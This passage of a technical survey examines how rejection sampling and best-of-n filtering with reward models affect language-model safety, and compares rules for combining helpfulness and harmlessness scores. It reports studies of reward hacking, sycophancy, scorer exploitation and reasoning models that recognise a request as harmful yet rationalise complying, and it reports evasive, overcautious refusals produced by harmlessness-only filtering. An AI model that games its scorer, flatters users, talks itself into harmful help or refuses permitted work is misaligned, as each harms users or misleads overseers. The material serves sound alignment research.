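Africa and Mani describe the experiment closest to ordinary rejection sampling fine-tuning in an appendix. They sampled several candidates for each prompt, scored them with Skywork-Reward-V2, a public reward model, and trained on the highest-scoring one. They ran this on four models with five random seeds each, as for the control. The table shows the share of the 20 runs in which each fault became rarer, followed by the average change in percentage points.

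| Fault | Most probable answer, no selection | Highest reward-model score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 70% (−7.1) | 65% (−6.2) |
| Emergent misalignment | 80% (−0.8) | 75% (−0.5) |
| Spurious correlation | 40% (+1.2) | 40% (+1.7) |
| Sycophancy | 30% (−0.7) | 10% (+1.5) |

The two columns are similar. Reward hacking fell by six points with the reward-model filter and by seven without any filter, so a developer who ran only the filtered version might wrongly credit the filter for the reduction. For sycophancy, the difference is 2.2 points in the wrong direction, and only two of the 20 filtered runs reduced sycophancy. Some of that difference may again be due to temperature, but it fits the earlier finding that reward models prefer agreement with a user's mistake on a substantial minority of questions.

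Africa and Mani also tested their models on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse, on which a higher score means more harmful help. (In one appendix passage they treat higher scores as safer, which contradicts the paper's figure.) The faulty models averaged 0.003 before consistency training and 0.113 after it, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs. Many of those runs had reduced the planted fault, so a developer who checked only that fault would have missed the increase in harmful help.

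StrongREJECT gives low scores both to refusals and to answers too poor to be useful, so some models' scores may have risen because their answers improved rather than because they refused less often. Comparing scores before and after training also cannot separate the effect of selection from the effect of training on generated text.

The study used artificial faults, and the sycophancy in particular came from about twenty examples in one narrow format. Faults that arise during normal training may be more or less stable than these.

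### What correctness filtering did to other abilities

Africa and Mani mainly tracked faults they had planted. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) measured ordinary abilities that the training set did not cover. They sampled five answers to each prompt, kept all the correct ones and fine-tuned the original model on them for two epochs. This is rejection sampling fine-tuning with correctness as the only criterion. They did this separately for instruction following, general knowledge and an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown.

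After each run, they tested the model on the other two tasks, on mathematics problems, and on two safety benchmarks. The table shows the average drop in accuracy across those five tests, in percentage points, for their two smallest models. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO and rewarded the same correct answers.

| Model and training task | Rejection sampling fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
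|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, instruction following | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, general knowledge | 34.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Countdown | 25.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, instruction following | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, general knowledge | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 | 0.9 |

These averages combine safety with other abilities, so they don't show how much of the loss was in safety. But the criterion can't fully explain the loss, because both methods used correctness and only one caused a serious loss.

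Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning training the model on answers from its current version, whereas their fine-tuning runs used answers from the original model throughout. When they drew and filtered new answers at the start of each epoch, two Qwen models reached similar or better accuracy on the training task with little or no loss elsewhere. A developer who already uses rejection sampling fine-tuning could make this change fairly easily.

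Filtering only for correctness can also make a model worse at conversation. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers from a separate 70-billion-parameter model that had passed a correctness test, then measured how often a judge preferred their replies to GPT-4's in ordinary conversation. Llama 3.1 8B won 41.6% of these comparisons before training, 23.5% after training on instruction following, 11.6% after training on general knowledge and none after training on Countdown. With reinforcement learning, its win rate stayed between 41% and 43%.

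The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, may cause much of this damage. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) repeated one of Chen and colleagues' worst cases, in which Llama 3.1 8B learned general knowledge from another model's answers. With different settings, ordinary fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning on the task and lost essentially nothing elsewhere.

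On a chemistry task, choosing settings only for the new skill gained 2.2 points more on chemistry than choosing them for the new skill and nine older abilities together, but lost 7.1 points more on the older abilities, which included two safety tests. Careful tuning did not always prevent such losses. On questions from the American bar exam, the best compromise gained 23.3 points but still lost 9.9 on older abilities. The main experiments used outside demonstrations, so it is unclear how well the result carries over to training on a model's own filtered answers.

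Joshi and colleagues tracked the training loss and how far the model's parameters had moved, but neither showed which runs had harmed the model's other abilities. Only testing those abilities did, so a developer can't rely on these two measurements for a warning.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, found a similar contrast on mathematics. They fine-tuned one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on worked solutions obtained from a stronger model by rejection sampling, and trained another copy by reinforcement learning on correct final answers. On tasks that did not involve reasoning, the fine-tuned copy stagnated or got worse, while the copy trained by reinforcement learning did better than the original model on nearly all of them.

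### Reasoning training and harmful requests

Good results on general benchmarks do not show that a model is still safe. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested nine models that developers had trained to reason about mathematics, science or code. The models had between 0.6 billion and 32 billion parameters and included versions of Qwen, Llama and Phi. They gave each model the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT and had GPT-5 rate each answer from 1, for no help, to 5. They counted any answer rated 2 or more as harmful, so even a mostly unhelpful answer counted if it gave one significant detail.

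By that measure, the reasoning models complied with 60% to 95% of the requests, while their predecessors complied with fewer than 5%. Yet when Yong and Bach asked the reasoning models whether the same requests were safe, the models classified 95% to 99% of them correctly. In many of the failures, the model wrote in its reasoning that the request was harmful, then gave an excuse for helping anyway.

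These results do not isolate the effect of a correctness filter. Yong and Bach describe the training data by subject and size, but do not say whether the developers had filtered the worked solutions for correct answers. The nine models were also trained differently: five with supervised training, two with reinforcement learning, one with both, and one by an unknown method. One of the two listed under reinforcement learning started from a model that already had supervised reasoning training, so some of its change may have come from that earlier stage.

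The other is the model that Huan and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning. Its criterion is known, because the reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. The model had improved on nearly all the non-reasoning benchmarks in their study, yet it complied with at least 60% of harmful requests in Yong and Bach's test. This also qualifies the reassuring reinforcement learning results of Chen and colleagues, since rewarding correct answers on mathematics can preserve or even improve most measured abilities while refusals of harmful requests become less common.

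A small amount of safety data reversed most of the damage. Yong and Bach retrained one of the models, s1.1-7B, starting from its predecessor and using its original 1,000 reasoning examples plus 50 examples of careful reasoning about safety. Harmful compliance fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, and scores on science and mathematics were no worse. The same method reduced harmful compliance in a Llama model from 81.7% to 8.1%. The protection was weaker on a separate set of prompts designed to get around refusals, where s1.1-7B's compliance fell from 90.7% to 19.7%.

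The 50 examples made up less than 5% of the training set. Even the strictest correctness filter could not have supplied them, because none of the original prompts called for a refusal.

### Uncertainty and readability

A correctness filter can teach a model to stop admitting ignorance, because "I don't know" is never a correct answer and is always discarded. Suppose that, on difficult questions, a model is right 30% of the time, wrong 50% of the time and admits ignorance the other 20%. If training on the filtered answers stops it from admitting ignorance but adds no knowledge, and its right and wrong answers keep their proportions, it will be right 37.5% of the time on similar questions and wrong 62.5%. It will be more accurate but will also mislead more people.

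Filtering for correctness can also affect calibration, the match between how confident a model sounds and how often it is right. Suppose half the candidates use the word "certainly" and are right 70% of the time, while the other half use "probably" and are right 50% of the time. Keeping only the correct answers raises the share with "certainly" from 50% to 58%. The wording did indicate accuracy in the original candidates, but a model that learns the more confident style without becoming more accurate will overstate its confidence on new questions. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one creates the same pressure, since hesitant and confident correct answers receive the same reward.

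Filtering for correctness can make a model's solutions more or less readable. Readability should improve if the model's clear derivations are more often correct than its confused ones. But if its long, repetitive solutions are more often correct than its shorter ones, people will find its work harder to check.

### Filtering for harmlessness alone

Filtering only for harmlessness, in turn, makes answers less helpful. In Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming work, in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, selecting for harmlessness produced evasive answers. Anthropic's early assistants trained by reinforcement learning were also evasive.

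Filtering for harmlessness raises the share of evasive answers most when the model's other answers often fail the test. Suppose 10% of a model's candidates are evasive and all of these pass. If 60% of the other candidates also pass, evasive answers make up 16% of the kept set. On more provocative prompts, where only 20% of the others pass, they make up 36%. Best-of-n sampling can raise the share further. If evasive answers always score highest for harmlessness, the best of sixteen candidates will be evasive 81% of the time.

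Safety training can also fail to make a model safer. *Beyond SFT* (2025) compares several sets of supervised safety data for reasoning models. STAR-1 made models safer, but two of the other sets had limited or negative effects. After training on one of those two, a model's safety score for explicit content fell from 0.52 to 0.49. The paper also describes a trade-off between safety and reasoning under supervised training. Yong and Bach avoided it with a few examples from STAR-1, but they mixed these with reasoning data and checked both safety and reasoning afterwards.

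## Combining several scores into one

When a filter uses one score, the scale doesn't matter. Best-of-n keeps the same candidate if a developer doubles every score or adds ten to it, because the order doesn't change. With two scores, the candidate that scores highest on one often scores lower than others on the second. The choice then depends on how many points of helpfulness make up for a lost point of harmlessness, and rescaling either score changes that number.

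Suppose the user who wanted to sedate a neighbor's dog gets six candidates, and two scorers rate each one from 0 to 1.

| Candidate | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| E | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| F | 0.85 | 0.45 |

A names a sedative and a dose, D is a brief refusal, and the rest fall in between. E is worse than B on both criteria, so there is no reason to keep it. The other five are non-dominated, meaning no other candidate scores at least as well on both criteria and better on at least one. Which of the five is best depends on the developer's priorities, and each is chosen by at least one of six simple acceptance rules. Two of the rules are weighted sums, which multiply each score by a weight and add the results.

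| Rule | Choice | Choice if every helpfulness score triples |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | A | A |
| Harmlessness only | D | D |
| Equal sum | C | A |
| Weighted sum (0.7 helpfulness, 0.3 harmlessness) | F | A |
| Product of the two scores | C | C |
| Highest weakest score | B | C and D tie |

C has the highest equal sum, 1.45. If the same helpfulness judgments were put on a scale from 0 to 3, A would have the highest sum, 3.05, and C would have 2.55. Fine-tuning on the selected answer would then train the model to recommend sedatives, even though only the scale had changed. Multiplying the scores avoids this problem, because tripling one score triples every product and leaves the ranking the same.

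The choice can also be very sensitive to the weights. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, F beats A by 0.730 to 0.725, but raising the helpfulness weight from 0.7 to 0.72 puts A ahead.

### Equal weights and unequal influence

A scorer that gives all candidates nearly the same score has little effect on the choice unless its weight is large. *Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) proves that a scorer's influence on a raw weighted sum is proportional to its weight multiplied by the standard deviation of its scores. The paper's system chooses among seven candidate continuations at each step as a model writes. Its scorers for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty had typical standard deviations of 0.0050, 0.0035 and 0.0008, so with equal weights the honesty scorer would have had about 9% of the influence instead of a third.

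When Karmakar and colleagues turned off the step that puts the scores on a common scale, a judge's average rating fell from 0.660 to 0.414 for honesty and from 0.792 to 0.596 for quality. Safety barely changed. We would expect this pattern from the standard deviations, but the test removed rescaling throughout the system, not only in the step that combines the three scores.

Training both reward models with the same preference formula makes a one-point gap represent the same level of agreement among people in both, but not a difference of the same importance. For example, nearly everyone might prefer an answer with a slightly better layout, while people disagree about whether another answer is dangerous.

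Scores have to be rescaled before they are added. *Two is better than one* (2026) reports that, in reinforcement learning with two rewards, adding the rewards first and then normalizing the total lowered accuracy because one reward outweighed the other. In best-of-n, normalizing the total would have no effect, since it doesn't change the order of the candidates.

### Putting scores on a common scale

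The usual remedy is to standardize each criterion by subtracting its average from every score and dividing by its standard deviation. For the six candidates, the standard deviations are 0.21 for helpfulness and 0.26 for harmlessness. C has the highest sum of standardized scores, and it would still have the highest if every helpfulness score tripled, because the standard deviation would triple too. Adding the standardized scores ranks the candidates the same way as weighting the original scores by about 0.55 for helpfulness and 0.45 for harmlessness.

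Subtracting the average doesn't change which candidate has the highest sum, since the sum for every candidate for the prompt shifts by the same amount. It matters if the developer pools candidates from different prompts, or combines the scores using a rule that gives zero a special meaning, such as multiplication.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, standardize each reward among the answers to one prompt before adding the rewards together. In reinforcement learning on tool use, mathematics and coding, this worked better than standardizing the total. They also found that when one objective was much easier than another, the model often concentrated on the easy one regardless of the weights. Filters have a similar limitation, because no choice of weights can select a candidate that does well on the harder criterion if there isn't one.

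Standardizing within each prompt can inflate trivial differences. Suppose the candidates for a mathematics problem are all harmless, and their scores have a standard deviation of 0.005 for harmlessness and 0.2 for helpfulness. After standardizing, a difference of 0.005 in harmlessness counts as much as one of 0.2 in helpfulness. A developer can avoid this by calculating the averages and standard deviations once, from answers to many prompts. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) also uses fixed values, but to keep the scale from drifting as the model changes during training.

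Replacing scores with ranks or quantiles removes the scale. If the lowest of the six candidates on each criterion gets 1 point and the highest gets 6, B gets 4 points on each and wins with a total of 8. E gets 6 in total and the others get 7. Without E, the other five tie with 6 points each, so adding or removing an answer that nobody would choose can decide the result. Ranks also discard the size of the differences, as *Inference-Time Scaling for Joint Audio-Video Generation* (2026) points out. The paper's other example, min–max scaling, sets the lowest score in the group to 0 and the highest to 1, so a single extreme score can leave all the others close together.

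Another option is to subtract the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. This centering gives reward models the common zero they lack, so a score of zero means the answer is as good as the reference. Centering doesn't make a point of helpfulness equal to a point of harmlessness, however, so a weighted sum of centered scores still depends on their units.

Rescaling scores might not improve rankings, even when the true labels are used to set the scale. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied scoring with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge model checks one at a time. For each criterion, they calculated the gain, which is the average score of answers that meet the criterion minus the average score of answers that don't. They used the true labels to rescale the scores so that every criterion had the same gain. With Mistral-7B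 as the judge, this lowered the share of candidate groups ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%.

Part of the reason is that dividing by a small gain also magnifies random error. Suppose the judge separates good answers from bad ones by 10 points on one criterion and by 1 point on another, with random errors of about 1 point on both. After rescaling, the errors on the second criterion are ten times as large as those on the first. A small gain may mean that the judge can't detect whether answers meet the criterion, in which case that criterion should have little influence. Standardizing has a similar weakness, because it gives a scorer whose scores are mostly noise as much influence as a reliable one.

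Fan and colleagues recommend clipping extreme scores instead. Their method divides all the scores in a group of candidates into a low cluster and a high cluster, finds the median of each, and moves any score outside those two medians to the nearer one. No single criterion can then put one candidate ahead of another by more than the distance between the medians. On the same data, the highest-ranked candidate was truly one of the best in 90.2% of groups, up from 87.1% with raw scores. Replacing Mistral-7B with a stronger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, helped more, raising the figure for raw scores to 96.2%. Clipping then added 1.2 points.

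### The answers a weighted sum never picks

Candidate B is non-dominated, yet no choice of weights makes it the winner. Let $w$ be the weight on helpfulness and $1-w$ the weight on harmlessness. The three relevant totals are

$$B: 0.65 + 0.05w \qquad C: 0.90 - 0.35w \qquad F: 0.45 + 0.40w$$

C beats B whenever $w$ is below 0.625, and F beats B whenever $w$ is above 0.571. Every weight satisfies at least one of these conditions, so B never wins. As $w$ rises from 0 to 1, the choice changes from D to C at 0.24, then to F at 0.60 and to A at 0.71.

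On a graph with helpfulness on the horizontal axis and harmlessness on the vertical, B lies at (0.70, 0.65), just below the straight line from C to F, which passes through (0.70, 0.675). Choosing by a weighted sum is like sliding a ruler toward the points from the upper right, at an angle set by the weights, and taking the first point it touches. At any angle, the ruler reaches C or F before B, so no weighted sum picks B. The survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) describes the same limitation for training in general, because a weighted sum can find solutions only where the set of best trade-offs bulges outward.

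Whether this matters depends on whether the developer cares about average scores or about each answer. If half of the training answers resembled C and half resembled F, their average scores would be 0.70 and 0.675, slightly better than B. But each user would get either a cautious answer with a helpfulness of 0.55 or a bold one with a harmlessness of 0.45, and never one that scores at least 0.65 on both. Changing the weights would only change which kind is more common.

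The Tchebycheff method can select B. It subtracts each of a candidate's scores from a perfect score of 1, multiplies each shortfall by that criterion's weight, and keeps the candidate whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With equal weights, this is the candidate whose lowest score is highest, which is B.

With other weights it can pick any of the non-dominated candidates. For example, it selects F, which falls short by 0.15 on helpfulness and 0.55 on harmlessness, if all helpfulness shortfalls are divided by 0.15 and all harmlessness shortfalls by 0.55. Both of F's weighted shortfalls are then 1. A candidate whose larger weighted shortfall was below 1 would have to beat F on both criteria, which is impossible if F is non-dominated.

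The advantage disappears if the criteria don't conflict. *Harmony Harness* (2026) uses the Tchebycheff method to improve the software around AI agents on two objectives. In early rounds of one experiment it found two non-dominated versions, but by the last round a single version was best on both objectives, so any sensible rule would have picked it. A developer can check how often the rules disagree by scoring the candidates for a few hundred prompts and counting the prompts where selecting by weighted sum and selecting by weakest score give different results.

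### Products and the log-sigmoid method

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived a combination rule from the aim that an answer should be good on every criterion. They start with one criterion and ask how a model's answers would be distributed if one kept only the good ones. Since a reward model can't say for certain whether an answer is good, the formula for a pass/fail filter changes slightly, with a probability in place of the 1 or 0:

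$$q(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)\,P(\text{good} \mid x, y)$$

Reinforcement learning usually maximizes a reward $u$ minus a penalty for KL divergence from the original model $p$. With a penalty of strength 1, the optimal model gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability proportional to $p(y \mid x)\,e^{u(x,y)}$. Sampling from the original model and keeping only the good answers gives the same distribution if $u$ is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good.

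Wang and colleagues call an answer good if people would prefer it to a reference answer. The preference formula behind the reward model gives the probability of that as $\sigma(r - r^{\text{ref}})$, where $r^{\text{ref}}$ is the reference answer's score and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. With two criteria, they assume that the two judgments of any given answer are independent, so the probability of being good on both is the product of the two probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

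$$u = \log \sigma\big(r_{\text{help}} - r_{\text{help}}^{\text{ref}}\big) + \log \sigma\big(r_{\text{harm}} - r_{\text{harm}}^{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Under this assumption, helpful answers can still be more harmful on average. It requires only that, for a given prompt and answer, whether people find the answer helpful is independent of whether they find it harmless. The two reward models contain no information about whether these judgments are related, so any method of combining the models' scores has to assume something about it.

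The transformed sum can rank two candidates differently from the raw sum. Suppose the reference scores are zero and the candidates have the following helpfulness and harmlessness scores.

| | Candidate X | Candidate Y |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 4 and −2 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Raw sum | 2 | 1 |
| Chance of beating each reference | 98% and 12% | 62% and 62% |
| Chance of beating both | 12% | 39% |
| Transformed sum | −2.15 | −0.95 |

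The raw sum ranks X higher, although X is probably harmful as well as very helpful, while the transformed sum ranks Y higher, which is more than three times as likely as X to be good on both criteria. The transformed score soon levels off above the reference, so raising X's helpfulness from 4 to 10 would add 6 to its raw sum but only 0.02 to its transformed sum. Below the reference the transformed score is almost linear, so lowering X's harmlessness from −2 to −8 would reduce its transformed sum by nearly 6.

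A developer could also use these probabilities for textbook rejection sampling, accepting X 12% of the time and Y 39% of the time. With a single criterion, the transformation doesn't change which response best-of-n selects, because it preserves the order of the scores.

If the scores of the six original candidates are already probabilities of beating a reference, the transformed sum ranks them in the same order as the product. C comes first with 0.495, followed by B with 0.455. But multiplying scores makes sense only if zero is meaningful on each scale. Min–max scaling turns the lowest score on each criterion into 0, after which B wins by 0.355 to 0.345. A and D get products of zero because each has the lowest score on a criterion, and the lowest scorers would get zero even if all six answers were excellent. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) combines several objectives for a recommendation system using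 min–max scaling and a weighted geometric mean. It replaces such zeros with a small positive number, and acknowledges that the geometric mean does not guarantee an improvement on every objective.

In the log-sigmoid method, the reference scores act as weights. Lowering the reference for helpfulness makes that score level off sooner, so harmlessness has more influence on the choice. If the references are too high, the method barely favors balanced candidates. For example, two candidates with centered scores of (−4, −4) and (−1, −7) have equal raw sums, and the transformed sum rates the balanced one only 1.3 times as likely to be good on both objectives. If both references were four points lower, the centered scores would be (0, 0) and (3, −3), and the ratio would be 5.5.

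Wang and colleagues tested the method with reward models trained on Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. For best-of-n, they set each reference to the median score of the original model's answers to the prompt and drew up to 191 candidates. They compared the method with weighted sums of the raw scores, for which they tried helpfulness weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported the best result. A candidate counted as a success if a separate, larger reward model scored it above the original model's median on both criteria.

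The transformed sum succeeded more often than the best weighted sum in both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Its winners also had more similar scores on the two criteria. In reinforcement learning, the difference was greatest when the model had moved far from its starting point, by which point training on raw scores had begun to exploit the reward models' errors. Best-of-n stays close to the original model, so its improvement probably came mostly from favoring answers that are good on both criteria.

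The test somewhat favored the new method. Success meant beating the median on both criteria, which the transformed sum estimates when the references are medians, but which a weighted sum isn't designed to maximize. The evaluating model was also trained on the same comparisons as the reward models, so it may have shared some of their mistakes.

Both parts of the transformation were necessary. In reinforcement learning for helpfulness alone, centering the scores without the log-sigmoid had no effect, and applying the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of zero made results worse. A fixed zero may be far too high or far too low, depending on the prompt.

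### Ranking by the weakest score

The equal sum, the product and the weakest score all belong to one family, the generalized means. For two positive scores $a$ and $b$,

$$M_p(a,b) = \left(\frac{a^p + b^p}{2}\right)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average, which ranks candidates in the same order as the equal sum. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks them in the same order as the product. As $p$ goes to minus infinity it becomes the smaller of the two scores. Among the six candidates, C has the highest combined score at $p = 1$, 0 and −1, and B has the highest when $p$ is below about −1.45.

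In *MINT*, Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) ranked candidates by their weakest score. They sampled eight candidates for each turn of a conversation, varying the instructions to make some more task-focused and others warmer. A judge model scored each candidate for progress on the task and for warmth. The candidate with the highest weakest score became the preferred answer and the one with the lowest became the rejected answer, unless their weakest scores differed by less than 0.25.

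They then trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Rejection sampling fine-tuning would have used only the preferred answers, so it might not produce gains of the same size.

The table shows average scores on held-out conversations. Tu and colleagues compared the emotional-support model with a version that had only supervised training, and the negotiation model with the original, untrained model.

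| | Emotional support | Price negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker score before | 0.37 | 0.583 |
| Weaker score after | 0.64 | 0.657 |
| Difference between the scores before | 0.26 | 0.177 |
| Difference between the scores after | 0.16 | 0.135 |

In emotional support, both scores rose, from 0.53 to 0.72 for progress and from 0.47 to 0.71 for warmth. The benefit did not last as long when the comparison model was already fairly balanced. In full negotiations with a simulated buyer, the advantage in the weaker score was 0.077 on the first turn and had almost vanished by the eighth. In emotional-support conversations, the trained model stayed ahead of the supervised version for all ten turns, but its lead over the model without any fine-tuning was gone by the fifth.

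These results don't show that selecting by the weakest score works better than selecting by the sum. Tu and colleagues compared their models with untrained models, supervised models and human replies, but not with a model trained on pairs chosen by the sum. They had saved all the candidates and scores, so this comparison would have required only one more training run. Since both scores rose, selecting by the sum might have produced similar results.

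The judge that selected the training answers also graded the finished models, so part of the improvement may reflect that judge's preferences. The claim that the model was more balanced than human supporters depends on the same judge. The two objectives were progress and warmth, and the study did not test whether the rule works as well for helpfulness and harmlessness, where the easiest way to do well on harmlessness is to refuse.

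Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FACES*, compare several rules on the same candidates. Their emotional support system uses five scores. Three measure how well it understood the user's appearance, emotions and situation, and two measure its choice of support strategy and its final reply. They used each rule to select the top quarter of the whole pool of 1,829 candidates for 369 prompts. They counted a selected candidate as a critical failure if its strategy or reply score was in the bottom quarter of the pool.

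| Rule | Average strategy score | Average reply score | Critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sum | 0.325 | 0.328 | 2.4% |
| Geometric mean | 0.313 | 0.317 | 0% |
| Weakest score | 0.314 | 0.311 | 0% |
| Average of the three understanding scores × strategy × reply | 0.343 | 0.346 | 0% |

The equal sum let through 11 bad candidates out of 457, and the other rules let through none. But its selections had higher average scores for strategy and reply than those chosen by the weakest score or the geometric mean. A developer might accept lower average scores if they worry more about rare disasters than about typical quality.

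The last rule did best on all three measures, partly because it was built around the two scores that define them. Ren and colleagues did not train a model on each rule's selection, so it is unclear whether removing 11 poor answers from 457 would noticeably change the trained model.

Picking the best answer to each prompt is harder than picking the best answers from a pool. Under the equal sum, the top-ranked candidate was a critical failure for 14.9% of prompts, and the paper's own rule reduced this only to 11.1%. For some prompts every candidate may be poor, so a rule that always keeps the best one will keep a poor answer. Requiring a minimum score would avoid this.

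The weakest-score rule also works only if equal scores mean equally serious problems. It ranks E (helpfulness 0.60, harmlessness 0.60) above C (helpfulness 0.55, harmlessness 0.90). If a harmlessness score of 0.60 means a real chance of killing the dog, while a helpfulness score of 0.55 means only that the answer is a little vague, C is clearly better. Standardizing the scores doesn't fix this, because a standardized score measures how an answer compares with the other candidates, not how much harm it could do.

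### When the scores are wrong

Selection favors answers that a scorer overrates. The highest-scoring of sixteen candidates ranks first partly because it is good and partly because the scorer made an error in its favor. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

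To estimate the size of the effect, suppose a score is the sum of an answer's true quality and a random error, both normally distributed with the same standard deviation. Such a scorer ranks pairs of answers correctly 75% of the time, about as often as the reward models described earlier. The highest-scoring of 16 answers on one criterion then appears to be 2.50 standard deviations of true quality above average, but its real advantage is 1.25.

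When responses are selected on two criteria, errors in both scorers affect the choice. If true helpfulness and harmlessness are unrelated, the response with the highest equally weighted sum of scores gains 0.88 standard deviations in true quality on each criterion, and its scores overstate each gain by another 0.88. If the two qualities have a correlation of −0.3, the real gain falls to 0.67 and the overstatement rises to 0.96, because the true qualities partly cancel in the sum while the independent errors do not. Combining scores is therefore least reliable when the objectives conflict, which is when developers most need a good way to combine them.

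In this calculation, the winner's true quality keeps rising with n, but more slowly than its score. In other cases, true quality can fall because bad answers are more common among the very highest scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct and incorrect answers. It shows that more samples can make the result worse when the scores of incorrect answers vary widely.

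For example, suppose correct and incorrect answers are equally common. Correct answers score 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and incorrect answers score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. About 62% of the answers that score above 1 are correct, but above 4, incorrect answers outnumber correct ones by 17 to 1. When n is small, the highest-scoring answer is more likely to be correct because correct answers have the higher average, but when n is very large, it is usually incorrect.

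A rare flaw in a scorer can have the same effect. If 2% of a model's answers have a feature that earns an extremely high helpfulness score but makes them useless, best-of-n keeps one of them 8% of the time with four candidates, 28% with sixteen and 73% with sixty-four. If a separate 2% of answers exploit a similar flaw in the harmlessness scorer, filtering on the raw sum can select either kind, and the chance of keeping one with sixteen candidates rises to about 48%.

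The log-sigmoid method and the weakest-score rule limit this kind of damage because an enormous score on one criterion can't make up for a bad score on the other. But if the helpfulness scorer gives high marks to long, polite refusals, those refusals will do well on both scores, and either rule will keep them. Using several reward models for each criterion helps with errors that the models don't share. *From Curiosity to Caution* cites evidence that such ensembles reduce this problem but do not eliminate it.

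A developer can also try to correct the reward model. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) retrained a reward model to give lower scores to its own best-of-n selections while still predicting people's preferences. They then measured how often a judge preferred the selected summaries to summaries written by people.

| Reward model | n = 16 | n = 32 | n = 64 | n = 128 |
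|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.4% | 32.0% | 32.0% | 34.2% |
| Retrained | 38.2% | 36.6% | 39.2% | 36.8% |

With the ordinary reward model, results kept improving up to 128 candidates, so its errors lowered quality without causing a collapse. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model, with no penalty for moving away from the original model, reduced the win rate to 7.2%. The trained model had reached a KL divergence of 192.6 from the original, while best-of-128 can't exceed 3.86. Best-of-n is safer partly because it stays close to the original model, although repeated rounds of filtering and training weaken that protection.

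Khalaf and colleagues describe four ways true quality can change as selection gets stronger: it can rise, fall, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. With a combined score, helpfulness and harmlessness may follow different patterns. For example, true helpfulness could still be rising at n = 16 when true harmlessness has been falling since n = 4, and the combined score would rise the whole time. To check for this, a developer can collect the selected responses at several values of n and have people, or a scorer not used in the selection, rate them on each criterion separately.

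## Requiring candidates to pass several tests

A combined score lets strength on one criterion offset weakness on another, which is sometimes unacceptable. An answer that could kill a dog is a bad training example however clear and friendly it is, and so is an elegant solution with the wrong result. A developer can prevent such trade-offs by setting a minimum score, or cut-off, for each criterion.

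Changing the units of a score doesn't have to change which candidates pass. If every helpfulness score triples, the developer can triple the cut-off and the same candidates pass. But a cut-off needs scores that are comparable across prompts, which a reward model trained on comparisons doesn't guarantee. A classifier that estimates the probability that an answer is unsafe is better suited to a cut-off, provided its estimates are accurate.

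### What happens near the line

The strictest rule is to keep a candidate only if it passes every test. This suits properties that an example is useless without, such as a correct final answer or a readable format. Where quality is a matter of degree, a developer can instead require a minimum level of safety and then rank the remaining candidates by helpfulness. This works well when most answers are safe enough and further differences in safety hardly matter. But the ranking ignores any safety beyond the minimum, so if the more helpful answers tend to be riskier, the selected answer will often be only just safe enough.

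A cut-off also rejects narrow misses along with complete failures. A minimum of 0.6 on both criteria keeps B and E from the six answers to the dog question but discards C, which scores 0.90 for harmlessness and 0.55 for helpfulness.

Errors in the scores also cause some good answers to fail and some bad ones to pass. With a cut-off of 0.6 and errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1, an answer with a true score of 0.62 fails 42% of the time, and one with a true score of 0.58 passes just as often. Adding tests rejects more good answers. An answer with a true score of 0.7 on each of three criteria passes any single test 84% of the time, but passes all three only 60% of the time if the errors are independent. A developer who would rather lose good answers than accept bad ones can set the cut-off above the true requirement, though fewer answers will then pass.

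### LaMDA and Sparrow

Two dialogue systems from 2022 combined safety and quality scores in different ways. *LaMDA* (2022) describes a Google model whose raters judged replies for safety and for three kinds of quality: whether a reply was sensible, specific to the conversation, and interesting. Judging sensibleness alone would not have been enough, because a program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scores 70% on it.

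Google fine-tuned LaMDA to predict these ratings for its own candidate replies. The system dropped candidates whose predicted safety fell below a threshold and ranked the rest by a weighted sum, in which sensibleness counted three times as much as each of the other two qualities. Google also ran the same scorers over 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the model's pretraining data, kept 800,000 of them (32%), and fine-tuned the model on those. This step filtered existing text rather than the model's own samples.

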